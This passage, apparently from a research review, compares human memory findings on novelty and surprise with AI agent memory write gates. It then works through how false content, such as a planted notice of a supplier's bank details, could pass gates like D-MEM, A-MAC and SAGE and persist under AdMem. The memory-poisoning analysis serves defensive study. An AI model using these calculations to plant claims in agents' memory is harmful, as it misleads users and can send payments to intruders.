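Most of the evidence comes from rats. When rats entered a part of their cage that experimenters had previously kept closed, dopamine release rose, and a drug that silenced the hippocampus's output area blocked nearly all the rise. In another experiment, a weak electrical stimulus strengthened connections between neurons when a rat was in a new cage but not in a familiar one. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors removed this effect, and a drug that activates them produced it in the familiar cage. Blocking the receptors in the hippocampus also impaired rats' memory of where a reward was, much more after six hours than after 20 minutes.

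In this model, novelty alone doesn't get information into long-term memory. Lisman and Grace argue that animals meet so much new material that storing it all could overwhelm memory and overwrite what is already there. The circuit therefore combines novelty with the animal's goals and with salience, which is whether the event matters for behaviour. When experimenters activated the novelty and salience pathways together, the number of dopamine cells firing in bursts nearly tripled. D-MEM is similar in that it multiplies novelty by a utility rating. SAGE's gate scores only novelty, with no counterpart to the goal and salience signals.

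*Novelty and Dopaminergic Modulation of Memory Persistence* (2019) revises the model by proposing two systems. In one, ordinary novelty acts through the VTA and mainly strengthens memory for the new experience itself. In the other, the locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, gives a broader boost to memories formed around the same time. *Locus Coeruleus and Dopamine-Dependent Memory Consolidation* calls this boost a "halo" that covers memories formed both before and after the event, so it can preserve trivial memories that would otherwise fade. The write gates described earlier have no such halo, because they score each candidate separately. Titans carries some surprise forward to later inputs, but not back to earlier ones.

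The evidence for the halo is less clear in people. Some studies found that people learned better after seeing something new, but *Novelty Before or After Word Learning Does Not Affect Subsequent Memory Performance* (2019) reports no effect in either order. *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* (2020) points out that the studies behind the loop model mostly created novelty by putting animals in a new environment. This is a very different kind of novelty from an unfamiliar sentence on a web page.

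### Memory for expected and unexpected events

People also remember things well when those things match their existing knowledge, such as a loaf of bread in a bakery. A framework called SLIMM combines this finding with better memory for surprising events. It predicts a U-shaped curve, with the best memory for events that are highly expected or highly surprising and the worst for those in between. According to SLIMM, expected events fit quickly into existing knowledge, while surprising ones cause the hippocampus to store a snapshot of the whole event.

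*Knowledge Is Power* was the first to report memory advantages for both expected and unexpected events within one experimental design. The experimenters taught people arbitrary rules, then tested their memory for events that followed the rules, broke them or were unrelated to them. In one variation, only the advantage for unexpected events remained, which suggests that the two advantages have different causes.

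Other experiments found no U-shape. In some, memory simply got better the more an object suited its scene. Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, ran four experiments with 138 people and found that the result depends on the test. Participants saw 200 scenes, each with an added object, such as a bear on a tennis court, and rated how expected or surprising the object was. They later said whether they recognised each object, and whether they had found it expected or surprising. The first experiment gave these results:

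| Correct answers | Highly expected | Moderately expected | Moderately surprising | Highly surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object | 73% | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| Remembering whether it was expected or surprising | 46% | 42% | 43% | 57% |

Recognition tended to fall as surprise rose in all four experiments, and in only one did it rise slightly again for the most surprising objects. Memory for the earlier judgement was U-shaped in all four. Neither result matches SLIMM, which predicted a U-shape for recognition and an advantage only for surprising objects in memory for the judgement. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that people attach a mental tag to clear cases and may later recall the tag without the scene. They also think that people use general knowledge to reconstruct scenes containing expected objects, which could hide a benefit of surprise when the memory was stored.

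Surprise may also have to matter to the person to improve memory. *Differential effects of contextual congruency on recognition and retrieval of perceptual details* (2026) reports no memory advantage for surprising objects and suggests this was because the surprise was irrelevant to the task. Pupillo, Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of prediction error on episodic memory encoding*, found that the effect of a prediction error depended on how the prediction turned out. By contrast, the review *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory* (2021) describes a study in which people remembered stories better when their surprises were harder to explain. Strong surprise can help people remember, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that more surprise means better memory.

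### Surprise and changes to existing memories

According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory can make it unstable for a time, and new information that arrives before it settles may change it. Sinclair and Barense (2018), in *Surprise and Destabilize*, tested whether surprise helps to trigger this instability. In their first study, 48 people watched 18 videos, each showing an action and its outcome. The next day they saw the videos again, some cut off just before the outcome, and then watched new videos. Interrupting a video made the memory of it more open to interference from the new videos, which led to false memories. Another 408 people rated the videos, and those rated more surprising when interrupted had produced more false memories.

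Sinclair and colleagues (2021) followed this with a brain-imaging study, *Prediction errors disrupt hippocampal representations and update episodic memories*. Twenty-four people watched 70 videos with clear endings, such as a batter hitting a home run. A day later they watched the videos again, but half stopped just before the ending, for example mid-swing. Participants later answered questions about the videos, and the researchers counted both correct and false details.

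Stronger activity in the hippocampus after a video predicted that the memory would stay intact if the video had been complete, but would change if it had been interrupted. The pattern of activity in the hippocampus grew more stable as each video ran. Surprise disrupted this pattern, and greater disruption predicted more change in the memory.

The experimenters controlled which videos stopped early, but the link between brain activity and later memory is a correlation in a small sample. False memories after an interruption may also have a simpler cause. *False Memories for Ending of Events* reports that people who saw videos stop abruptly sometimes remembered endings they hadn't seen, perhaps because they imagined an ending and later mistook it for part of the video. Sinclair and Barense had tested a related possibility, that people confused the old videos with the new ones, and found that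 the effect depended on timing in the way reconsolidation predicts.

Attempts to replicate reconsolidation effects in people have had mixed success. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* (2022) reports three experiments in which interfering material impaired memory no more after a reminder than without one, and lists six such failures in total, including earlier work. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) reports an unsuccessful replication with fear memories. Neither paper used Sinclair's interrupted videos, so they are stronger evidence against the general theory than against the 2021 result.

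Sinclair suggests using the effect in teaching, according to Neuroscience News' *An Element of Surprise Is the Recipe for Creating False Memories*. Teachers would ask students to predict an answer and then give them surprising feedback, which should help them remember it. But if surprise does open memories to change, it could make a correct memory as easy to replace as a mistaken one.

### Misinformation and forgotten sources

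The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus planted false details in people's memories without surprising them. For *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), she and her colleagues showed 195 students slides of a car accident in which a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The students then answered questions, one of which mentioned a sign in passing by asking whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped there. Half of the students got a question that mentioned the wrong sign. After a short delay, they all had to choose the slide they had seen. Of the students whose question mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one.

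In *Reactions to Blatantly Contradictory Information* (1979), Loftus found that false information was less effective at changing people's memories when it was conspicuous. Participants saw a thief take a red wallet and later read that the wallet was brown. Nearly all still remembered a red wallet, and the obvious error made them more resistant to subtler errors elsewhere in the text.

Psychologists disagree about what misinformation does to the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) ran similar experiments, but in the final test they replaced the false detail with one that nobody had mentioned. Misled participants then picked the true detail about as often as participants who had not been misled. The original memory apparently survived, and people in the earlier experiments may have chosen the false detail because they remembered reading it.

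A source-monitoring error is remembering a claim but misjudging where it came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argue that memories don't usually come with a label naming their source, and that people infer it from clues such as how much visual detail a memory contains. Jacoby and colleagues (1989) demonstrated one consequence in *Becoming Famous Overnight*. People read a list of names they knew were not famous. A day later, they were more likely to judge those names famous than they were other unknown names, because the names felt familiar and they had forgotten why.

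When Lindsay and Johnson (1989) asked people whether they had seen each detail in a picture or read it in a text, the effect of misleading text disappeared. People had kept some information about the source but didn't use it in an ordinary memory test. Provenance records could fail in the same way if an agent stores them but doesn't consult them.

### Repetition and belief

People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that plausible statements were true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart. The average rating of repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of new statements barely changed. This illusory truth effect occurs with both true and false statements. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015)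 found it even for false statements that contradicted what people knew. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

A novelty gate would tend to respond to repetition in the opposite way from people, because a claim is less novel once stored. Memory systems that track belief can behave more like people. In the supplier example, a second false notice left Nous nearly sure of the false account. The calculation treated that notice as independent evidence, although both notices could have come from the same intruder.

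### False news on Twitter

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that false news is more novel than true news. The study covers about 126,000 stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. Around 3 million people tweeted them more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

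To measure novelty, the study compared the topics of stories that a sample of users retweeted with the topics of tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories by about the same amount, so they don't explain why false stories spread more.

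However, the study measured sharing and didn't test whether anyone remembered or believed the stories. Vosoughi and colleagues also said they couldn't show that novelty caused the retweets. Juul and Ugander (2021) later compared true and false stories that had reached similar numbers of people and found that most of the differences in how they spread disappeared. This suggests that false stories were more infectious but didn't spread in a distinctive pattern.

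The novelty finding is still relevant to write gates, because the study's measure of novelty resembles a gate's distance score more than human surprise. If false claims usually differ more from what a system has already stored, a gate that favours distance will admit more of them. But the Twitter stories were mostly rumours that had attracted fact-checkers, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the ordinary documents an office assistant reads.

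### How far the comparison with agents holds

Some parts of human memory have close counterparts in AI agents. Nemori compares a prediction with what happened and stores the difference, much as Lisman and Grace think CA1 does. Agents can also lose track of sources. An assistant that saves a claim from a web page without the address is much like the people who misjudged the names in Jacoby's experiment. Such misattributed memories also matter in attacks on agents.

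Similar mechanisms can still give opposite results in people and AI agents. The wrong road sign got into students' memories partly because it was an unremarkable detail in a familiar scene. If an agent's memory already held the correct description, an embedding-based gate would be more likely to discard the false one as a repetition. Modirshanechi and colleagues showed that surprise has no single definition, so evidence about one kind of surprise in people may not apply to a system that measures another.

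Agents lack several features of human memory or implement them very differently. Emotion affects what people store, and the closest equivalent in the systems described earlier is EVAF's valence score, which is only a number calculated from text. During sleep, the brain replays recent experiences and gradually works them into general knowledge, whereas an agent that merges its memories on a schedule follows whatever procedure its developer wrote. People also forget most everyday events, such as what they ate a few weeks ago, while a text store keeps every sentence unless a rule removes it.

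Agents can also store things exactly. Gorlo and colleagues' robot keeps the original video frames, whereas a person partly reconstructs an event each time they recall it. Reading a sentence from a text store normally leaves it unchanged, so there is no unstable period like the one reconsolidation theory describes. Some systems do revise old memories when something new arrives, as D-MEM does for high-scoring inputs, but a programmed threshold triggers the revision.

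For these reasons, a write rule's resemblance to the brain is not evidence that the rule is safe, or that it is dangerous, since some of the differences between the two favour the agent. A false sentence in a text store may be as clear after a year as on the day the agent saved it, but an administrator who finds it can delete it completely, which nobody can do with a person's false memory of a stop sign.

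## How false content can satisfy a novelty rule

A false claim can be just as new as a true one, so a memory system can't reject it on novelty alone. How much an attacker could gain depends on what else the write gate measures and what the memory already holds.

No published experiment appears to have attacked a novelty or surprise gate in an agent's memory, or compared such a gate with another kind under attack. The evidence comes from a few related experiments and from what the published formulas allow. The calculations in this section show how a formula would score an input, but not how often an attack on the whole system would succeed.

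### The nearest experiments

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, come closest, because they tested a novelty-only gate on a mixture of true and false facts. Their full gate combines novelty with the source's reputation and a label for the type of source. The test set held 10 correct facts from reputable sources and 40 unverified, outdated or machine-written claims from sources with poor reputations. All 50 closely resembled the questions that a language model later answered using whatever the gate had stored.

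| What the gate used | Correct answers | Items stored (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 13% | 50 |
| Novelty | 58% | 15.8 |
| Reputation | 94% | 12.6 |
| Reputation and novelty | 98% | 16.4 |
| Reputation, novelty and source label | 100% | 12.8 |

Novelty was by far the weakest signal, and its accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Zahn and Chana say this is because embeddings can't separate correct from incorrect facts when both are close in meaning to the question. Even so, the novelty gate did far better than storing everything, although the figures for storing everything come from a separate set of runs.

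The false items had not been written to look new, so this tested noise rather than an attack. The comparison also favours reputation, because facts from reputable sources in this test set were nearly always correct. When Zahn and Chana put false facts into 5% of the reputable sources, the gate's accuracy fell from 98% to 78%. When they put them into 30% of those sources, accuracy fell to 30%. The supplier example is closer to this second test, since the false notice is on the supplier's real website.

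Another test used Wikipedia facts, with four false statements for every true one. Without source labels, a gate based on reputation and novelty stored 72 of the 73 true statements and 83 of the 292 false ones. Accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 85.2% for storing everything. These figures don't show how much novelty contributed.

Researchers have attacked uncertainty rules directly in another field, active learning, where a program chooses the unlabelled examples it would learn most from and asks a person to label them. It often chooses the ones it is least sure about. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, warned that this helps an attacker, who can supply examples close to the boundary between two classes. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) had already reported a small experiment with such an attack. The program selected the attacker's examples in every round, and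 its accuracy suffered for the first 15 queries. The same attack had little effect on a different selection rule, although that rule tended to pick too many examples from one class.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, designed images to satisfy an uncertainty rule. They added a faint pattern to 0.5% of the images in a pool, so that a classifier trained on them would later misread any image carrying the pattern. A search procedure then repeatedly altered each planted image and kept the version that made the classifier most uncertain. When the program selected images by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, it chose 29.1% of the planted images before this search and 89.4% after 15 rounds. Random selection chose 8.6%. The finished classifier misread 43.7% of images carrying the pattern, compared with 16.4% under random selection.

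The size of the effect depended on how the program measured uncertainty. With a rule that used only the gap between the two most likely classes, the program chose 35.5% of the planted images after the same search.

These attackers had a copy of the model. When Zhi and colleagues tried the same method on other models, the program chose the planted images about as often as random selection did, because models differ in which images they are unsure about. The images kept their correct labels, so the experiment involved hidden patterns, not false statements. Few AI agents store more when uncertain, so this kind of attack would apply to few of them.

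An attacker might need less inside knowledge to satisfy a novelty rule than an uncertainty rule, because uncertainty depends on the internal details of one model. An invented product or policy is missing from any memory that holds only true information, so an attacker can be fairly sure it will be new without reading the store. The exact novelty score would still depend on the wording and on what else the store contains.

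### Three inputs to D-MEM

D-MEM multiplies a utility rating by a novelty score, after adding 0.4 to the novelty score. Suppose that recent inputs had an average similarity of 0.75 to their closest stored memory, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The office assistant then receives three inputs:

- A fabrication on a fresh subject, such as a loyalty scheme that the supplier doesn't run. Its similarity to the closest memory is 0.70.
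- A true restatement of the supplier's bank details in other words, with a similarity of 0.85.
- A contradiction that repeats the stored sentence with a different account number, with a similarity of 0.95.

The fabrication's similarity is one standard deviation below the average, so its novelty is sigmoid(1), or 0.73. If the language model rates its utility at 0.9, the result is 0.9 × (0.73 + 0.4), or 1.02, which D-MEM caps at 1. The table gives the results for all three inputs at three utility ratings.

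| Input | Novelty | Utility 0.9 | Utility 0.7 | Utility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication on a fresh subject | 0.73 | 1.00: store and revise | 0.79: store and revise | 0.57: store |
| True restatement | 0.12 | 0.47: store | 0.36: store | 0.26: skip |
| Contradiction in the same words | 0.02 | 0.38: store | 0.29: skip | 0.21: skip |

At a utility of 0.9, D-MEM stores both the true statement and the fabrication, but only the fabrication triggers the revision of older memories. Song and Xin wanted contradictions to trigger revision, but the contradiction has almost the same embedding as the stored fact and scores lowest.

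The similarities in this example are assumed, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. With the same average and standard deviation, an input with a utility of 0.9 triggers revision if its similarity is below about 0.775, so one of average novelty qualifies. Above a similarity of about 0.79, even an input with a perfect utility rating can't trigger revision. A false claim that contradicts a stored fact would have to be worded quite differently from that fact to get below this limit.

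The novelty score also depends on recent inputs. If a repetitive conversation has raised the average similarity to 0.85, an input with a similarity of 0.80 gets a novelty score of 0.73. With the original average of 0.75, the same input would get 0.27. An attacker who takes part in the conversation could influence that average, but the intruder on the supplier's website has much less control over it.

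Nearly everything looks new at the start, when the memory is almost empty. Song and Xin therefore added a warm-up period in which D-MEM can store inputs but can't revise older memories. D-MEM could still store a false claim that arrives during this period, and it would then compare later inputs with that claim.

The formula shows when revision would start, but a language model determines how the older memories are linked and rewritten, and it may leave them mostly unchanged if a fabrication resembles none of them. D-MEM was also designed to score what users say, so text from a web page would reach the gate only if a developer routed what the agent reads through it or the user repeated the claim.

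### Utility as the main barrier

In D-MEM, an input with a utility of 0.5 or less cannot trigger revision. Even at 0.5, the score would reach the required 0.7 only if novelty were exactly 1, and the sigmoid function always gives a value below 1. The fabrication in the example needs a utility of about 0.27 to be stored and 0.62 to trigger revision, so the utility rating is the main obstacle for an attacker.

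SAGE has no such obstacle, because its gate scores only novelty, not usefulness. In the earlier example of ten stored memories with κ = 10, a fresh fabrication again scores higher than a contradiction. A fabrication with a similarity of 0 to all ten memories has a novelty of 0.5, while a contradiction with a similarity of 0.95 to one memory and 0 to the other nine has a novelty of about 0.14. The only other filter is the step that extracts candidates from the text.

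D-MEM's utility rating measures how long information is likely to matter. A language model sorts each input into passing remarks, information that will matter for days or weeks, and information that will matter for months or longer. A false notice about a supplier's bank account belongs in the same category as a true one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes a similar weakness in loosely worded write policies, which leave the model to infer what belongs in memory, so an attacker can succeed with content that merely looks relevant or important.

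There is some evidence that invented text can get past a utility rating without anyone designing it to. In Song and Xin's test with synthetic noise, D-MEM skipped a smaller share of the noise than of the real conversation. They explain that the noise generator sometimes wrote plausible, well-formed remarks, which the model rated as slightly relevant. This noise was harmless, so the result doesn't give a success rate for attacks. (Song and Xin also report better "adversarial" results for D-MEM than for A-MEM, but that is the benchmark's name for a type of trick question and has nothing to do with attackers.)

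In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a utility score against an attack. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memory of agents that run on small devices such as robots. It estimates each memory's value from how likely the agent is to retrieve it, how much it helps and how compactly it stores the original experience. They added four poisoned memories per run, all written to look useful for the attacker's chosen queries. The attack succeeded 75% of the time when the system kept every memory and 79% of the time when it selected by value alone. When the score also accounted for where each memory came from, the attack never succeeded.

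Selecting memories by value offered no protection here, perhaps partly because of how CURATOR estimates helpfulness. The system has no record of the right answers, so it checks whether the agent's answers become more consistent when a memory is available. A false memory that leads to the same wrong answer every time could therefore count as helpful.

CURATOR also penalises very specific memories that are far from the agent's usual tasks, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding novelty. When it used this penalty without information about the memories' origin, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. The poisoned memories may have been close to the usual tasks, since they were meant to affect future queries. Wu and colleagues didn't test a gate that rewards novelty, so their results support the point about utility but not the D-MEM calculation as a whole.

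### What A-MAC's confidence score measures

Zhang and colleagues use ROUGE-L to measure confidence, one of the five scores that A-MAC adds together. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in two texts, though not necessarily side by side. A-MAC compares the candidate with each part of the conversation that might support it and keeps the highest result.

If the supplier's page is part of the conversation record, a candidate that copies the false notice word for word has a confidence of 1. A true memory that the model paraphrased would score lower, because fewer of its words match. The measure is meant to catch details that the model made up, but it may miss those too. If a model copies an eight-word sentence but changes the account number, seven of the eight words still match, so the confidence is about 0.88.

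A claim the agent has just read also has a recency score of 1. If all five weights are 0.2, confidence and recency contribute 0.40 of the 0.55 needed for admission, so the other three factors have to average only 0.25.

Suppose that the false notice contradicts a stored account number, and that it scores 0.9 for utility, 0.8 for type and only 0.1 for novelty. The total is

0.2 × (0.9 + 1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.76

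A-MAC admits the notice even though it looks almost entirely familiar. A fresh fabrication with a novelty of 0.3 and the same other scores would get 0.80 and also be admitted. The real weights are not equal, but A-MAC would admit the notice under a wide range of them. If the other four factors share the remaining weight equally, novelty would need more than 45% of the total weight for its low score to keep the notice out. Such a large weight is unlikely, given how little A-MAC's accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues removed novelty.

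Most of the gates described earlier combine novelty with other factors, which is a fair objection to treating novelty alone as a weakness. In A-MAC, an attacker would gain very little by making a claim look new. But the other factors help against false content only if they depend on its truth or its source, and none of A-MAC's five factors does. D-MEM's multiplication is somewhat stricter, because a claim needs both utility and some novelty to change older memories.

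Whether a gate keeps out false content depends on how it combines its factors as well as which ones it includes. *Human-Like Lifelong Memory* (2026) proposes scoring inputs on six channels, including novelty and trust in the source, and protecting any item that scores high on at least one. Under that rule, a very novel claim would stay in memory even if its source were untrusted.

The 2019 review of attacks on classifiers describes a more promising way to combine selection rules, in which the program picks one at random each time and so selects the attacker's examples less often. Zhi and colleagues suggest the same defence because it is harder to tailor an input to a rule that keeps changing. The idea is untested for agent memory, and it would probably help only if the rules disagreed about the planted content. A fabrication that looks both new and useful might satisfy most of them.

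### The advantage of the first claim

A novelty gate compares each candidate with what the memory already holds, so which claim survives can depend on which arrives first. Suppose the first bank details the assistant reads for a new supplier are false. If the true details then arrive in similar wording, with a similarity of 0.95 to the false ones, the simplest novelty formula gives them a score of 0.05. At a utility of 0.7, as in the table above, D-MEM would skip them and put them in its separate buffer of skipped text. SAGE would probably ignore them or merge them with the false entry, which its gate never deletes.

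A novelty rule also protects a true claim that arrived first, because a later false notice on the same subject looks redundant. But an attacker, unlike someone reporting accurate information, can choose the subject and timing so that the memory is likely to hold nothing relevant, for example by writing about a new supplier or a recent policy change.

When a candidate conflicts with a stored memory, A-MAC compares their total scores, so the outcome can depend on whether it recalculates the stored memory's recency first. Suppose the first claim had a novelty of 0.6 when it arrived and otherwise scored the same as the later claim. Its original total of 0.86 gives it the advantage over the later claim, which has 0.76. But recency falls almost to zero within a month. If A-MAC recalculates it, the first claim's total drops to about 0.66, and A-MAC replaces that claim with a merged version.

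Zhang and colleagues also leave unclear what happens to a candidate that loses this comparison. They write that the system keeps the higher-scoring version, but their pseudocode adds the losing candidate to the store as a separate memory. If the system follows the pseudocode, the assistant would hold two account numbers for the same supplier, and retrieval would determine which one it used.

Systems that compare the meaning of texts can favour the latest claim instead. Mem0 and Nemori, for example, can delete an older memory that a new one contradicts, so an attacker would do better to make their claim last. These systems can accept a genuine correction more easily than a gate based on embeddings can, but they can accept a false one just as easily.

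No experiment seems to have measured the first-claim advantage. The wide variation in Zahn and Chana's novelty-only results is consistent with it, because a gate that rejects near-duplicates tends to keep whichever version of a fact it receives first. But they don't attribute the variation to order, and some of it must be chance, since each of the five runs had only ten questions. A direct test would send the same true and false claims to one gate in both orders and compare what it stored.

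### Why one exposure may be enough

A claim is most novel the first time a system encounters it, so an attacker does not need to repeat it. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a neural network's memory changes in proportion to a salience score. The first time an item appears, the score approaches its maximum and the network stores the item at full strength. Routine inputs barely change the memory. This design is meant to record new content reliably, but the salience score does not distinguish new facts from new falsehoods.

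Titans, by Behrouz and colleagues, has a similar property, although it gradually forgets, which may remove the effect of a single input. Nobody seems to have published an attack on its surprise rule.

A single exposure can get past other kinds of g
ate as well as novelty gates. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs one interaction with an agent and no ability to read or edit its memory, and Yang and colleagues inserted each piece of poisoned text only once. Novelty gates differ in treating a repeated claim as redundant, so an attacker gains little by posting the same text on twenty pages. In systems that keep every copy, repetition could make a false claim look well established.

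However, the gate can only detect copies whose embeddings are similar. An attacker who described one false claim in several unrelated contexts might therefore get several versions of it stored.

### Comparison with storing everything

A memory system that stores everything will also store whatever an attacker plants, so a novelty gate can't admit more false claims than a system with no gate would from the same inputs. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored the planted content in 98% of attempts on average, and the only two that ever failed to store it were the two that rewrite their inputs. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports that adding a summarising step before storage lowered the success rate of planting malicious memories from about 100% to between 61% and 64% in most settings.

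A novelty rule can make false claims a larger share of what an agent remembers. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 statements, of which 10 are false. Most of the true ones repeat things it already knows, so the rule admits 99 of the 990 true statements and 9 of the 10 false ones. The agent then stores 108 statements, and 8.3% of them are false, compared with 1% if it had stored everything. These numbers are invented, but the false share rises whenever false statements are more likely to pass than true ones.

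The loss of repetition may matter more than the overall share. If the assistant has read the supplier's true account number on 20 invoices and the false one on a single web page, a search of a complete record would return mostly true entries. A novelty gate might keep only one entry for each number, so the assistant could no longer tell that one had much more support than the other.

This could also explain why novelty helped in Zahn and Chana's experiment, where false items outnumbered correct ones by four to one. With no gate, accuracy was 100% when the ratio was two to one, 16.7% at four to one and zero at six to one. A gate that removes near-duplicates would make the numbers of false and correct items more even, which helps when most of the copies are false but does harm when most are true. Most are true for an office assistant with years of genuine invoices and one altered web page,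 but most could be false for an assistant that searches the open web for an obscure product.

Ordinary material already in a store can also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues gave agents around 50 earlier conversations before the poisoned text arrived. The five memory systems stored the poison about as often as they did without those conversations, but all of them retrieved it less often. The retrieval rate fell by more than 30 percentage points in two systems and from 56% to 8% in a third, Letta. None of the five had a novelty gate. If a gate had removed much of the earlier material as repetitive, the poison might have had less competition for retrieval, although removing text on unrelated subjects would make little difference.

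A designer could avoid some of these problems by counting repetitions instead of discarding them. The gate would keep one entry for the true account and record that 20 invoices supported it. This would save nearly as much space. However, an attacker can also publish 20 copies of a false account, so the count would be useful only if the sources were independent.

### Novelty as a warning sign

A system could also treat a high novelty score as a reason for suspicion and store very unusual inputs only after a person or another program had checked them. In the D-MEM example, this would catch the invented loyalty scheme and let the restatement through. It would miss the contradiction, which is the least novel of the three and could do the most harm.

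Such a rule would also hold back a great deal of accurate information, because the first mention of a real supplier is as new as the first mention of an invented one. The number of false alarms would depend on how often the assistant encountered new subjects. Checking each new supplier might be practical in an office that deals with the same few every month.

*MEMSAD* (2026) describes a check that compares each candidate memory with past user questions and rejects those that resemble the questions too closely. An attacker has a reason to write a planted memory that resembles likely questions, because the agent is then more likely to retrieve it. Such a memory can still be far from everything already stored, so a system could measure both distances and examine more closely any candidate that is close to users' questions but far from stored memories.

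## How long planted content lasts

After a false claim passes the write gate, the system may merge it with other entries, rewrite it, rank it lower or remove it. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides forgetting into passive and active kinds. Passive forgetting depends on time or order of arrival. MemoryBank, for example, lets an entry fade unless something reinforces it. Active forgetting targets particular content, as when Zep marks an outdated entry as invalid without erasing it. Passive forgetting affects true and false claims alike, while active forgetting removes or invalidates a false claim only if something shows that it is wrong or out of date.

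### How AdMem rates its memories

*AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method, in which an entry's survival depends on what happens when the agent uses it. Before each action, the agent states the outcome it expects. A second language model, the critic, compares the expected outcome with the actual one. It gives a reward of 1 if the outcome met the expectation and advanced the task, and 0 otherwise. The critic then writes a memory of the action, including what might have worked better.

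These memories are advice on how to act. Each has a utility between 0 and 1, the system's estimate of the probability that following the advice will help. Before the next action, AdMem scores each memory by multiplying its utility by the similarity between the situation it came from and the present one. The agent receives the three highest-scoring memories, except any that don't score above 0.1.

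AdMem gives each new entry the maximum utility of 1 because it can't learn whether advice is useful without trying it. This favours uncertain entries at retrieval rather than at storage, and it can rank an untested false entry above sound advice. Suppose AdMem retrieves a sound entry without any others, and 60% of the actions that entry informs succeed. The update rule then moves the entry's score towards 0.6. An unused false entry has a score equal to its similarity, so it would rank first with a similarity of 0.7.

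Wang and colleagues call the starting value a vulnerability because it gives an entry top priority before any evidence exists. A lower value would weaken an attack but might prevent useful new entries from ever being retrieved. They didn't test this trade-off or report any adversarial tests.

AdMem solved 441 of 707 ordinary tasks, compared with 388 for an agent that kept no memory between tasks and 312 for a system that stores workflows and never removes them. Each figure comes from a single run, and the tests don't show how much of the gain came from removing bad entries.

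### How slowly a failing entry fades

When an action fails, AdMem lowers the utility of every entry it retrieved for that action:

v ← v − ησ / (1 − vσ)

Here v is the entry's utility, σ is its similarity to the current situation and η is the step size, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.001. With a similarity of 0.9, the first failure lowers a new entry's utility by 0.0009/0.1, or 0.009. The drops then get smaller, reaching about 0.0016 at a utility of 0.5.

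Treating the steps as continuous and integrating gives the number of failures needed to bring the utility down from 1 to v:

n ≈ [(1 − v) − (σ/2)(1 − v²)] / (ησ)

For v = 0.5, this is 0.1625/0.0009, or about 181 failures. The entry drops below the retrieval threshold when 0.9 × v is less than 0.1, which happens when its utility v falls below about 0.11. That takes 0.4444/0.0009, or about 494 failures. Applying the rule one failure at a time gives 180 and 493.

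| Failed uses | Utility | Score at similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 180 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 493 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the office assistant pays the supplier five times a month and retrieves the false advice once per payment, 493 failures would take more than eight years. With a looser match, at a similarity of 0.5, the entry would fall below the threshold only after about 1,120 failures.

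Other entries could push the false one out of the agent's context sooner, because AdMem retrieves only three entries. If three other relevant entries kept a score of 0.6, they would displace the false one after about 93 failures. But there may be no such entries for a new supplier or an unusual task.

An entry below the threshold stays in the store until it has been there for 500 retrieval rounds and the system retrieves it in fewer than 1% of rounds. If that percentage covers the entry's whole life, an entry that the agent has already used 493 times would need to be more than 49,300 rounds old before AdMem could delete it. A percentage based on recent rounds would fall much faster.

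These numbers also limit what the benchmark results can show. Three of the eight task sets had 20 tasks each, with at most 30 steps per task, so a full pass through one set took at most 600 steps. In that pass, an entry could fall below the threshold only if the agent retrieved it and failed at nearly every step.

### False content that causes no failure

The calculation assumes that every use of the false entry fails in a way the critic can observe. In the supplier example, the agent expects the bank to accept the payment, and the bank does, so the critic gives a reward of 1 even though the money has gone to the intruder. AdMem judges a single action by the observation that immediately follows it, and a plan by what happens before the task ends. A complaint from the supplier six weeks later would come too late to change the reward for that payment.

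A success raises the utilities of the retrieved entries, up to a maximum of 1. The false advice starts at 1 and each payment appears to succeed, so its utility stays there. Occasional failures make little difference. When AdMem retrieves one entry at a time, the entry's utility settles near the share of its uses that succeed, so it would stay above the threshold of 0.1 unless over 90% of them failed. If three entries with equal utilities were always retrieved together, they would stay above the threshold as long as at least about 27% of actions succeeded.

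The rule also credits an entry that the agent retrieved but ignored, so a false entry could keep a high utility because the model completed its tasks well without using it. False advice that does cause failures lowers the utility of any sound entries retrieved with it. An attacker may also be able to influence the reward directly, because the critic reads text from the same outside sources as the agent.

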